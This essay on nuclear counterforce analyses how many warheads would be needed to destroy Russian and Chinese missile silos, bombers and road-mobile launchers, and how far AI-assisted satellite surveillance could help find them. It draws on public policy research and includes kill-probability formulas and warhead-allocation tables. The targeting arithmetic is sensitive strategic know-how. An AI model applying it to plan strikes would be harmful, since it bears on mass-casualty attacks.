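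## Missile silos and bomber bases

Silos are the easiest part of a nuclear force to find. American satellites have photographed Russia's silo fields since the Cold War, and the two governments exchanged data on them under arms control treaties. China did not announce its new silos, but in June 2021 independent researchers spotted 119 of them under construction on commercial satellite images, according to USCC's *China’s Nuclear Forces* (2021), part of a report by a US congressional commission. Two years later China's defence ministry still refused to confirm or deny them and accused the Pentagon of sensationalizing "the nonexistent", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025). Nobody with direct links to the Chinese state spoke publicly about the project until September 2026, according to the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina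 prvi put priznala što drži u silosima u pustinji* (2026).

AI therefore adds very little to the search. Whether a silo survives depends on how accurate the attacking warheads are, how much force the silo can withstand, and how many warheads the attacker can spare for it.

### The chance that a warhead destroys a silo

Analysts usually assume that a silo fails once the pressure of the blast wave passes a certain level, which they call its hardness. For modern silos this may be a few thousand pounds per square inch (psi). A warhead's lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which it can still produce that pressure. Its accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target in which half of all shots would land. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the single-shot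 kill probability (SSKP), the chance that one warhead destroys the silo:

SSKP = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If a warhead's lethal radius equals its circular error probable (CEP), its chance of destroying the silo, called the single-shot kill probability (SSKP), is 50 per cent. If the lethal radius is 1.82 times the CEP, the SSKP is 90 per cent. The silo's chance of surviving two warheads is (1 − SSKP)², which is 1 per cent when the SSKP is 90 per cent.

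Accuracy matters more than explosive power because a warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its yield. If a warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, doubling its yield raises that chance to about 97 per cent, while halving its circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of warheads are expected to land, raises it to 99.99 per cent. The defender can strengthen its silos, but doubling their hardness only lowers the original 90 per cent chance to about 77 per cent.

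The table assumes a round figure of 90 per cent per warhead. Snyder's calculations for American nuclear ballistic missiles are typically well above that. The Chinese figure of 350 covers the silos built or begun since 2020.

| Warheads per silo | Russia: warheads used on 126 silos | Silos left on average | Chance that none is left | China: warheads used on 350 silos | Silos left on average | Chance that none is left |
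|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 13 | almost nil | 350 | 35 | almost nil |
| 2 | 252 | 1.3 | 28% | 700 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 3 | 378 | 0.1 | 88% | 1,050 | 0.4 | 70% |

Two warheads per silo would leave about one Russian silo and three or four Chinese ones intact. An attacker who wanted to be fairly sure of destroying every silo would need a third warhead for each, and would still have a 30 percent chance of leaving at least one Chinese silo intact.

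A real attack would probably destroy fewer silos than the formula predicts. The formula leaves out missiles that break down on the way. If one warhead in five failed to arrive, each warhead's chance of destroying its silo would fall from 90 to 72 per cent, and two warheads per silo would leave about ten Russian silos and 27 Chinese ones intact. The formula also treats the two shots as independent, but a fault in the guidance system could make both miss, and debris from the first explosion could wreck the second warhead.

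Hardness is not a sharp threshold either, because a larger bomb pushes for longer. A silo that survives 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton explosion might not survive the same pressure from a one-megaton explosion. Soil and groundwater matter too. Snyder still considers the standard formula a good approximation, but people have misused it. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a veteran American official, used it to argue that a Soviet first strike could credibly threaten America's silos. Critics soon found that he had left out important factors, and American analysts were later found to have exaggerated the capabilities of Soviet missiles. A forecast that assumes AI will make an attacker's missiles more accurate could be wrong for the same reasons.

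### What the attacker spends and what it removes

Russian and Chinese silos differ more in what an attacker gains by hitting them than in how well they withstand an attack. The table below assumes two attacking warheads per silo. The Russian numbers come from the force table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). In each range, the lower number is how many warheads the missiles probably carry now, and the higher number is how many they can carry.

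| Silos | Number | Warheads in them | Attacking warheads | Warheads removed per attacking warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian SS-18 | 40 | 200 to 400 | 80 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Russian Yars | 24 | 72 | 48 | 1.5 |
| Russian Topol-M and Avangard | 62 | 62 | 124 | 0.5 |
| All Russian silos | 126 | 334 to 534 | 252 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Chinese desert silos, one warhead in each | 320 | 320 | 640 | 0.5 |
| Chinese desert silos with the present 150 warheads | 320 | 150 | 640 | 0.2 |

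If Russia's missiles were fully loaded, each attacking warhead would destroy about two Russian warheads. Most of this gain comes from the SS-18, a heavy Soviet-era missile that can carry ten warheads. An attacker could destroy well over half of the warheads in Russian silos by using 80 warheads on the 40 SS-18 silos. The 62 silos for single-warhead missiles are as poor a target as the Chinese silos, and some may be empty because Russia has begun removing its Topol-M missiles to make room for the Yars.

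That replacement will make Russia's silos better targets, since a Yars carries up to three warheads and a Topol-M only one. Russia also plans to put the Sarmat, another ten-warhead missile, in up to 46 silos. The Sarmat was due to enter service in 2018, but in September 2024 one exploded and badly damaged its test silo. Kristensen and colleagues count the May 2026 test as the missile's first known successful test since April 2022.

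China, by contrast, has spread its warheads thinly over many silos, which would use up an attacker's warheads even if almost none of the silos survived. The attacker would have to use two warheads for every one it destroyed in the 320 desert silos, even if all of them held missiles. Attacking all 350 new silos would take 700 warheads, nearly half of the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy. That would leave far fewer to blanket the areas where mobile launchers might be hiding, and the United States would also want to hold some back to deter Russia.

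AI might reduce the number of warheads needed by helping the attacker see quickly which silos its first warheads had missed. If the attacker fired a second warhead only at those, it would need about 385 warheads for the 350 silos instead of 700, and would still leave three or four silos intact. But the defender could launch the missiles in the surviving silos before the second warheads arrived.

### Yumen, Hami and Yulin

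China began building the three desert silo fields in March 2020. Yumen, in Gansu province, has 120 silos on about 1,110 square kilometres, and Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, has 110 on about 1,030. The field analysts call Yulin, west of Ordos in Inner Mongolia, has 90 on about 830. The silos are roughly three kilometres apart. They form an almost perfect triangular grid at Yumen and Hami but are arranged less regularly at Yulin.

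This spacing prevents one warhead from destroying two silos. According to the blast-pressure formula that Snyder quotes, a one-megaton explosion halfway between two silos would produce about 45 psi at each, but destroying them would take a few thousand psi.

Kristensen and colleagues have found underground installations at Yumen and Hami, but none so far at Yulin. These could store warheads, which need protection from desert heat, dust and floods. Tunnelling at Yumen began in early 2025 and was continuing in March 2026. The Reuters report *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes a sprawling network of military sites under construction near the silos.

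The number of silos that hold missiles is still disputed. The Pentagon's figure is more than 100, which Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports is about a third of them. Kristensen and colleagues could not confirm that figure from commercial images, though the Pentagon may have relied on other intelligence. They add that construction continues at all three fields, which may be years from full operation.

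If an attacker knew which 150 of China's 320 silos were loaded, it could attack only those, using 300 warheads. Otherwise it would have to use 640 warheads to attack all 320, so the empty silos work as decoys. AI could help identify the loaded silos by searching years of satellite images for the convoys, cranes and covers that accompany loading, though China could stage false loadings or cover empty silos.

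Covers over silos have already caused some confusion. In April and May 2024, commercial images showed camouflage structures over more than 30 silos at Yumen, too low for crews to load a missile underneath. Kristensen and colleagues connect them with American intelligence reports from earlier that year that corruption had left China with silo lids that did not open well enough to launch the missiles effectively. Crews repairing or replacing a lid would have to leave the silo open for a long time, which would explain the covers. The Pentagon later judged that the corruption investigation had probably led to repairs that made the silos more ready for use. A missile under a jammed lid can't be launched in retaliation, but an attacker that doesn't know about the lid still has to use two warheads on the silo.

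### Two or three survivors

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* simulates an American strike with submarine-launched nuclear warheads on China's silos, as they were in 2025 and as they might be in 2035. It builds on the model in Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) and takes its figures for warhead accuracy and silo hardness from earlier studies. For 2035, it assumes that half of China's ICBMs have warheads mated to them in peacetime.

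In the 2025 case, China could not expect any of its silos to survive. By 2035, no more than two or three ICBMs would survive, even if China filled all its new silos and kept a warhead on every missile. The simple calculation, which gives each attacking warhead a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, leaves three or four, so the result does not seem to depend on the details of the model. It does assume that the attacking warheads are highly accurate and that China does not launch its missiles before they land.

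CSIS concludes that the silos may make an attack harder but do not meaningfully improve China's ability to retaliate. Whether two or three missiles would be enough to deter an attack depends partly on what China's leaders and their opponents consider enough. Zhang recounts that Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Wu finds that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured against the Soviet Union in 1984 or the United States in 2000 and 2010, and infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

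Zhang argues that Chinese leaders eventually decided their small force no longer met their own standard. The construction of 350 silos fits his account better than it fits the idea that China is still content with uncertain retaliation. His account doesn't explain why China chose silos, which CSIS calls a poor way to survive a first strike. Kristensen and colleagues think China probably had several motives, including faster launch, a better balance between silos and mobile launchers, and national prestige.

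### Conventional missiles against silos

The exchange changes if the attacker doesn't have to use nuclear warheads. Snyder calculates that two types of American conventional cruise missile, the sea-launched Tomahawk and the air-launched JASSM, would be about as lethal to silos as American nuclear missiles. Each shot would typically have a well over 90 per cent chance of success. Half of these missiles land within about three metres of their target. In his analysis, the weapon burrows into the ground and explodes, and the shaking destroys the missile inside the silo. He is more sceptical of an attack straight through the lid, which would need even better accuracy and could be hindered by extra shielding or even a layer of soil.

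If he is right, the attacker could save its nuclear warheads for other targets. But the details of how silos cushion their missiles against shock are not public, so he relies on an indirect comparison of the ground motion from conventional and nuclear explosions, and nobody outside government can check the result against a real silo.

Snyder also writes that these missiles could reach Russian and Chinese silos from plausible launch points. Kristensen and colleagues say that the three Chinese fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, and CSIS agrees. They have the better case about those fields, which are farther inland than nearly all of China's other ICBM bases, at least while China can keep American ships and bombers at a distance. Russia is more exposed because some of its silos are in European Russia, and Poland and Finland already have the JASSM. Since 2011 Russia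 has insisted that any new arms control treaty cover American long-range conventional weapons.

A cruise missile of this kind flies slower than sound and takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. Hundreds of them would have to get past air defences before the defender could launch its own missiles. CSIS points out that the United States might also have used up much of its stock earlier in a war with China. The much cheaper military hardware that Pimpale forecasts would matter more here than any improvement in finding targets. If AI allowed an attacker to build thousands of accurate conventional missiles with a longer range, it could attack China's silos without using up nuclear warheads, though it would still use up missiles.

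### Bombers

A bomber parked in the open takes far less force to destroy than a silo. After 18 months of planning, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb, using small drones hidden in cargo trucks. CSIS reports that the drones hit 40 aircraft, and cites experts who think they may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Using satellite images, Kristensen and colleagues count seven Tu-95 bombers destroyed and one more reportedly damaged, roughly a tenth of the long-range fleet at the time. Their count is a more reliable measure of lasting losses than the higher figures, which include the shorter-range Tu-22M3 and leave out bombers that were already unfit to fly.

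Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, a base in the Far East, and scattered its newer Tu-160s. This makes another truck-borne attack harder, but having so many bombers on one airfield makes them an easy target for a single nuclear warhead. The bombers are not armed in peacetime, so a surprise attack on a handful of bases could destroy most of Russia's bomber force. In a crisis, Russia could arm the aircraft within hours or days and spread them out or put them in the air. They could then fire cruise missiles from long range.

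China's bombers matter less to an attacker worried about its own cities. The H-6N bomber can refuel in the air but lacks intercontinental range, and the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command said in February 2026 that China had "a regional bomber force at best". A longer-range stealth bomber, the H-20, is still in development. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 20 H-6Ns have a nuclear role, each with one ballistic missile. The only base with a confirmed nuclear mission has mountain tunnels wide enough for the aircraft.

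## Road-mobile missile launchers

A road-mobile launcher is easy to destroy but hard to find, the reverse of a silo. A nuclear explosion can wreck it from several kilometres away, so it survives only while the attacker does not know where it is. AI that sorts through satellite images could therefore threaten mobile launchers much more than silos.

Russia has 198 mobile launchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) force table, 18 for the single-warhead Topol-M and 180 for the Yars, which carries up to three warheads. Fully loaded, they carry 558 warheads, about half of Russia's ICBM total. The Bulletin's table for China lists 104 launchers for the single-warhead DF-31A and DF-31AG and 28 for the DF-41, which carries up to three warheads. Together these account for 188 warheads, nearly half of China's ICBM total. China's mobile missiles do not have the range problem of its submarines,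 since the DF-31A flies 11,200 kilometres and can reach most of the continental United States from most of the areas where China deploys it.

### Launchers in garrison

A Russian mobile regiment normally has nine launchers. Each launcher can fire its missile from inside its own garage, but the garage gives almost no protection against a blast. At nine per regiment, Russia's 198 mobile launchers make up 22 regiments, so an attacker would need 44 warheads to put two on every garrison. If four-fifths of the launchers were in garrison, each attacking warhead would destroy about ten Russian warheads, compared with about two at best in an attack on Russia's silos as a whole. China has about a dozen mobile ICBM brigades, so attacking them with two warheads each would take about 24.

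The outcome of a surprise attack therefore depends mostly on how many launchers are away from their garrisons on an ordinary day. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that both countries keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime and that without warning they would be "sitting targets". This may not be entirely true of Russia. According to an undated Soviet-era note on mobile missiles, *Справка по ракетным комплексам мобильного базирования*, 20 per cent of the mobile regiments were on patrol routes or in field positions at any time. If Russia still kept that share in the field, about 40 launchers with up to 110 warheads would escape an attack on the garrisons.

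Nobody outside the Russian military knows what share of its road-mobile launchers is on patrol at any given time. The Defence Ministry regularly publicises patrols, and *Formidable "Yars" of the Yoshkar-Ola Missile Division on Combat Duty* (www1.ru, 2025) describes one from July 2025, but these reports do not give that figure. Even ten launchers on patrol would carry up to 30 warheads.

China also stores the warheads for its mobile launchers separately. The Rocket Force groups its brigades under regional commands, called bases, and each base has a unit that stores and transports warheads. Kristensen and colleagues report that warheads for the mobile brigades are probably attached to missiles at the base level, whereas crews at the new silo fields probably attach them on site. A Chinese mobile brigade that left its garrison at short notice might therefore have no warheads for its missiles.

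Russia does not have enough garages for its road-mobile missile units. All of its mobile divisions have received newer missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues find that Russia has not enlarged every garrison to fit the extra vehicles. Some support vehicles stand outside under camouflage nets, and construction has slowed or stalled at several sites, leaving whole units on temporary concrete. FAS's *A Rare Look Inside a Russian ICBM Base* describes a base near Novosibirsk that has no vehicle garages at all. Troops there usually keep the launchers under camouflage, but they have sometimes switched from green covers to white ones well before the first snow.

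Software can use such habits by checking every new satellite image of a garrison, counting the vehicles parked outside, and raising an alarm when some of them leave. Closed garages prevent this counting, but Kristensen and colleagues still estimated the number of DF-41 launchers from the number of garages. They also note that Chinese bases increasingly follow standard layouts, which should make the bases easier for an algorithm to recognise.

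An attacker could gain a lot from watching launcher bases, even if it could not track a single launcher on the road. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that merely detecting preparations for dispersal could tempt a government to strike before the launchers had left. Whether the defender could order them out in time depends on its warning system.

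### Cameras and radar

An attacker has to search for dispersed launchers mostly from space, because its aircraft cannot fly over Russia or China in peacetime and would face air defences in a war. Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that both conditions are met over land about 30 per cent of the time. Using a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, they also found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1 per cent of the time, and three of the four less than 10 per cent. Russia's seven mobile divisions are spread from north-west of Moscow to eastern Siberia, so an attacker that relied on cameras would almost never see all of them at once, however good its software.

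Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Radar can also pick out moving vehicles, because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. This small change is difficult to detect from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars travelling at only 8 kilometres an hour.

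The main obstacle to tracking mobile launchers by satellite used to be cost. Fetter and Sankaran recount that in 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for this purpose. It would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. The system could have imaged a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time, with a resolution of one metre. Raising coverage to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each additional one.

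Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 of them, at $5 million to $10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. Each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites could. Matching the area covered by the 21 large satellites would therefore take 2,100 small ones, at a cost of $10 billion to $21 billion excluding launch. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. If AI also cut the price of hardware by a factor of ten, as Pimpale expects, cost would no longer be much of an obstacle for a large military power.

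### Telling a launcher from a lorry

Thousands of satellites would take far more pictures than people could examine, so the attacker would depend on software to find the launchers. This software could mark suspicious vehicles in a radar image of a wide area and direct a sharper sensor to each one. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that pairing radar with cameras in this way makes hiding much harder, because a launcher's camouflage then has to defeat both.

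Mobile launchers are hard to pick out because roads are full of other trucks. Suppose an algorithm recognises 99 launchers out of 100 and mistakes only one ordinary truck in 1,000 for a launcher. In a search area with 300,000 heavy trucks, it would wrongly mark 300 of them, which is more than the number of mobile ICBM launchers in either country. A second look would remove most of these errors if they were random, but it would not help if the defender had disguised trucks as launchers or launchers as trucks.

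In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried hiding a missile and its launcher inside a vehicle that looked from the outside just like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Today's launchers are much more distinctive, but they can still be confused with one another. At a parade in 2025, China displayed a new missile, the DF-61, on a launcher that looked just like the DF-41's, and Kristensen and colleagues cannot tell which of the two appears in a March 2026 satellite image of the Chifeng base.

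An attacker would want to destroy both of those, so the mistake would not matter. But it would waste warheads if it mistook a shorter-range DF-26 for an intercontinental missile. The DF-26's launcher has six axles and the DF-31AG's has eight. Software could count the axles in a sharp picture of an uncovered vehicle, but not through a net.

Software trained on peacetime images may also perform poorly in a war. A country can keep its best decoys and camouflage out of its exercises, so that the attacker can't test its software against them. Fetter and Sankaran accept that software might adapt during a long conventional war, but they doubt there would be enough time for this in the run-up to a nuclear war.

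### How fast a sighting goes out of date

A launcher keeps moving after a satellite has seen it. If it can drive at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it may be anywhere in a circle with area

*A* = π(*vt*)²

If one warhead destroys every launcher within a distance *R*, the attacker needs at least

*N* = (*vt*/*R*)²

warheads to cover the circle. The real number is higher, because the areas of destruction have to overlap to leave no gaps. The clock runs until the warheads land, so *t* includes the time to analyse the image, the time to decide and the flight of the missile.

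Suppose a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and each warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. A satellite sees the launcher 15 minutes before the attacker fires, and the missile takes another 15 minutes to arrive. The launcher can travel 15 kilometres by then, so it may be anywhere in about 700 square kilometres, and the attacker needs at least nine warheads to cover that area. Only the age of the sighting changes in the table.

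| Case | Time from sighting to impact | Distance the launcher can travel | Minimum warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous tracking until the attacker fires | 15 minutes | 7.5 km | 3 |
| Sighting 15 minutes old at launch | 30 minutes | 15 km | 9 |
| The same, but analysts need 30 more minutes to check the image | 60 minutes | 30 km | 36 |
| Sighting four hours old at launch | 255 minutes | 128 km | about 650 |

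The SkySats, a group of 21 commercial camera satellites, pass over a given place about six times a day, or once every four hours on average. Faster image analysis would not shorten that gap. It helps most when the attacker already has frequent coverage and its analysts cause most of the delay. Software that checked an image immediately instead of in half an hour would cut the number of warheads needed for each launcher from 36 to nine.

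At nine warheads per launcher, covering all 132 Chinese launchers separately would take nearly 1,200 warheads, and covering the 198 Russian ones would take nearly 1,800, more than the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy. The totals would be somewhat lower in practice, because launchers from one unit often stay close together and a single barrage could cover several. With continuous tracking, the attacker might need as few as 400 warheads for China and 600 for Russia. AI can't reduce these numbers much further as long as the attacker uses ballistic missiles, because the launchers can keep driving while the missiles are in flight.

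Roads can help the attacker by limiting where a launcher can go. On a road without junctions, the launcher in the example could be anywhere along 30 kilometres, and covering that stretch would take three warheads instead of nine. Each junction adds to the places it could be. Software trained on years of images might also predict which turns a unit would take or which clearings it would use, unless its commanders had varied their routes.

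Aircraft or drones waiting overhead could strike a launcher within a minute or two of its appearance, which would avoid the need for a barrage. But CSIS points out that they could survive there only with control of the air, which the United States could not be sure of in a war with China.

### Countermeasures

In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, the nuclear policy researcher Thomas MacDonald simulated different groups of radar satellites, modelled how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position, and worked out how the attacker would spread its warheads over the places where launchers might be. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat the system. He therefore thought radar satellites were unlikely to seriously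 undermine the survival of mobile missiles.

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford University, MacDonald (2023) argued that other scholars had greatly underestimated how hard it is to track mobile launchers because they implicitly assumed that the defender would operate them badly. He said that simple changes in how crews operate would be enough to protect the launchers today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them in the near future.

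His cost estimate now seems less likely to hold up than the argument about countermeasures. The estimate predates much of the growth in cheap radar satellites, and AI could lower the cost further. The countermeasures depend less on satellite costs. When a launcher stops, it disappears from radar that detects moving vehicles. The attacker then has to find it again with imaging radar, which can take sharp pictures of small areas or coarse pictures of large ones. Crews who know when satellites pass can drive between passes, although a group of thousands of satellites would leave them few gaps.

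Fetter and Sankaran list other ways to protect launchers. A defender can jam radar or cover vehicles with radar-absorbing material, and launcher crews can communicate in very short bursts or over land lines so that satellites cannot locate their radios. Generative AI could produce false radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic, and a defender could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. AI would thus also help the side hiding the launchers, which would know exactly what they look and sound like.

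All this assumes competent use. The white covers near Novosibirsk are a small example of the poor practice that MacDonald says other scholars assume. However, a unit exercising in peacetime has less reason to be careful than one expecting an attack.

The defender can also attack the satellites. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile divisions to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think it may be partly intended to blind spy satellites. A laser that dazzles a camera does not affect a radar in the same way. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2026) reports that commercial radar satellites have alarmed Russian analysts because they can image the ground through cloud and make much of Russia's traditional camouflage and deception ineffective. Russian military writers increasingly treat Western commercial satellites as legitimate targets.

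Shooting down a few dozen large satellites would once have ended an attacker's search for mobile launchers. A network of thousands can keep working after many losses, and the attacker can launch replacements. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable a great many satellites at once, and American officials have accused Russia of developing such a weapon. But Russia is very unlikely to use one outside a crisis or war, so it would not protect its launchers from a surprise attack.

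China has no publicly confirmed equivalent of Peresvet in its brigades, but it has long considered simpler countermeasures. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined whether a proposed American radar system could follow the DF-31, the first of China's current family of mobile ICBMs. Li, then at Tsinghua University in Beijing, doubted that the system could track the missiles persistently if China took fairly simple precautions. But he noted that the United States had so many warheads that it might destroy the missiles anyway. Since then, the deployed American arsenal has shrunk and China's mobile force has grown.

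Another response is to build more missiles. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that better tracking would therefore feed an arms race. At the time, the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in hunting mobile missiles.

### Russian forests and Chinese tunnels

Russia moves its launchers to make them harder to find. In the Yoshkar-Ola exercise, crews drove up to 100 kilometres, set up field positions and camouflaged their vehicles. Army Recognition's *Russia drills deployment of mobile RS-24 Yars nuclear missiles across Siberia* reports that in December 2025, units in Siberia moved at night, changed position quickly and split into battalions, while small drones monitored the routes. Forest covers much of the land around the garrisons. The trees hide parked launchers from cameras and weaken the short-wavelength radar signals that most small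 satellites use.

The number of warheads an attacker would need depends heavily on the length of these marches. Suppose the attacker had no sightings but was confident that every launcher was within 100 kilometres of the centre of its division. The seven circles would cover about 220,000 square kilometres, and blanketing them would take about 2,800 of the warheads from the earlier example. If the launchers never went farther than 50 kilometres, 700 would be enough. In a crisis, Russia can raise the number needed by sending launchers farther than they go in exercises, provided that it can guard and supply them there. It also plans a successor to the Yars that would be more mobile and harder to detect.

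China relies more than Russia does on hiding its launchers underground. In a crisis, its mobile brigades would drive from their garrisons to mountain tunnels, wait there, and come out to fire. Analysts cited by Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages of Chinese alert, with mobile units told to enter launch sites only at the fifth stage, just before the final order to fire. China has also built launch positions for its mobile missiles. In March 2022, about 24 DF-26 launchers exercised on new pads along a road in a mountain valley. The DF-31AG, which seven brigades operate, handles rough ground better than the older DF-31A, so its crews should depend less on prepared positions.

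A tunnel hides a launcher from every kind of satellite and protects it from much of the blast. But tunnels can't move, and their construction leaves roads, spoil heaps and entrances that software could look for in years of old images. An attacker who knew where the entrances were could try to collapse them and trap the launchers inside. CSIS argues that the United States has shown it can cut off access to deeply buried sites with conventional weapons. Part of the hunt for Chinese launchers would then resemble an attack on silos, in which the attacker knows where the targets are but not which ones are full. China has not published how many tunnels it has, but if it had three for each launcher, the attacker would have to close nearly 400, some with several entrances.

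An eight-axle Russian launcher is conspicuous on an empty Siberian road, though it can soon turn off under the trees. Many Chinese brigades have a denser road network nearby, with much more heavy traffic that an algorithm could mistake for launchers. Both protect Chinese launchers on the drive from garrison to tunnel, when they are probably most exposed.

### How many Chinese launchers would survive

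The CSIS simulation of a strike on China's silos also covers China's mobile launchers. It builds on Wu's model, in which the launchers leave their garrisons for underground forward sites in a crisis and American sensors get several chances to detect them. CSIS uses Wu's detection probabilities and assumes that by 2035 every brigade China now has or is forming will have all its launchers.

Very few mobile launchers survive in the model if China is on day-to-day alert, because nearly all are in garrison. If China is on raised alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Twenty-two launchers is a sixth of the 132 China has today, and a smaller share of the larger force that CSIS assumes for 2035.

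Because an attacker has several chances to detect each launcher, a moderate improvement at every stage can greatly reduce the number that survive. In a hypothetical example, if the attacker had a 30 per cent chance of finding and destroying a launcher at each of three stages, 34 per cent of the launchers would survive, or 45 out of 132. If AI raised the chance at each stage to 50 per cent, about 12 per cent would survive, or 16 launchers, which is nearly two-thirds fewer.

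Kristensen and colleagues think no attacker could stop every missile in China's mountain tunnels. This is compatible with CSIS's figure of 22 surviving launchers when China's forces are on raised alert. The larger difference between the two accounts is that Kristensen and colleagues expect a period of tension before an attack, while CSIS also calculates what would happen without one.

CSIS and Kristensen and colleagues also differ on how much the surviving missiles matter. CSIS notes that 30 warheads of 425 kilotons each would devastate American cities, but says advocates of better missile defences hope to intercept an attack of that size. Kristensen and colleagues consider retaliation credible as long as some missiles survive. CSIS also expects American surveillance to keep improving and believes the United States can attack tunnels, while the view that full disarmament is impossible depends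 on the tunnels remaining too numerous or too well hidden for an attack to destroy every missile.

It is more plausible that a few launchers would survive than that none would. To have even a 50 per cent chance of destroying all 132, an attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each one, if the outcomes were independent. They might not be, because AI could expose most of the launchers at once by finding a flaw they all shared, such as a telltale radio signal. Equally, an effective decoy could protect most of them.

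CSIS cautions that if the United States kept half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, it would not have enough left for this kind of attack on China and would have to use conventional missiles as well.

No equivalent public model appears to exist for Russia's mobile launchers. MacDonald's thesis comes closest, with simulated attacks on a "peer" and a "sub-peer" based on real nuclear forces, but its purpose was to estimate how many satellites tracking would require. As a very rough comparison, if one-sixth of Russia's 198 launchers survived, 33 would remain, with up to 93 warheads. Russia's surviving launchers would carry about three times as many warheads as China's, mainly because most of Russia's missiles carry several each. In a surprise attack, Russia might still have armed launchers on patrol, while China would probably have none. Pimpale expects satellites and AI to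 be able to find most dispersed launchers, subject to countermeasures, but that would still leave Russia with dozens of warheads.

### Launcher hunts in Iraq and Iran

No military has hunted nuclear-armed launchers in a war, so the practical evidence comes from hunts for conventionally armed ones. American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraq's Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, and scholars have relied heavily on that failure. CSIS cites a 2014 objection by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that the available intelligence and the stakes in the Scud hunt were very different from those in a hunt for strategic weapons. CSIS considers Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran a closer parallel.

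Israel had prepared for years, infiltrating Iran's military enterprise and smuggling attack drones into the country before the war. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in the waves that followed. Israel claims that it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

Those figures come from one of the combatants, and even if accurate, they leave about 240 launchers. This was still a considerable success for Israel, because Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads and Iran had to fire them in large numbers to do serious damage. An attacker that missed two-thirds of Russia's or China's mobile launchers would face dozens or hundreds of nuclear warheads. Israel also had 12 days to hunt launchers and could attack them after they revealed themselves by firing, whereas a nuclear first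 strike would have to destroy them before they fired.

Iran's mobile missile force resembles China's more than Russia's. Both Iran and China keep much of their mobile force near fixed storage sites, and Israel struck those sites as well as the launchers. But China is far larger and has much stronger air defences, and the United States might not be able to keep aircraft over inland China as Israel did over Iran. Russia's force differs more from Iran's because its mobile missiles already have their warheads, and some may be on patrol in the forest when an attack begins.

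Of Israel's methods, infiltration might transfer best to Russia or China. Drones hidden near a garrison or tunnel entrance do not have to wait for a satellite pass or fly for 15 minutes, so they would remove most of the delay that protects a moving launcher. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb showed that Russia is vulnerable to this kind of attack, but it only had to reach aircraft at five bases. To disarm the mobile forces this way, an attacker would have to hide drones near some 22 regiments in Russia, or a dozen brigades and an unknown number of tunnels in China, and keep them all secret until they struck at the same time.

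## Early warning and the time to decide

A first strike can destroy only missiles that are still on the ground when its warheads arrive. If the defender detects the attack and fires within about 20 minutes, even a perfectly accurate attacker may hit empty silos. To launch on warning, a country needs working sensors, leaders who can agree on a nuclear strike within minutes, and missiles already fitted with warheads. Russia has all of these to some degree. China is still building up its sensors, and most of its missiles may have no warheads fitted.

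### From alarm to launch

The exhaust of a rising missile is bright in infrared, so a satellite can see it within about a minute. Ground radar is then needed to confirm the attack and work out where the warheads are going, but it can't see over the horizon. An ICBM at the top of its arc, about 1,200 kilometres up, is visible to radars up to about 3,600 kilometres away. A radar near the defender's border therefore first sees the missile about halfway through a 10,000-kilometre flight.

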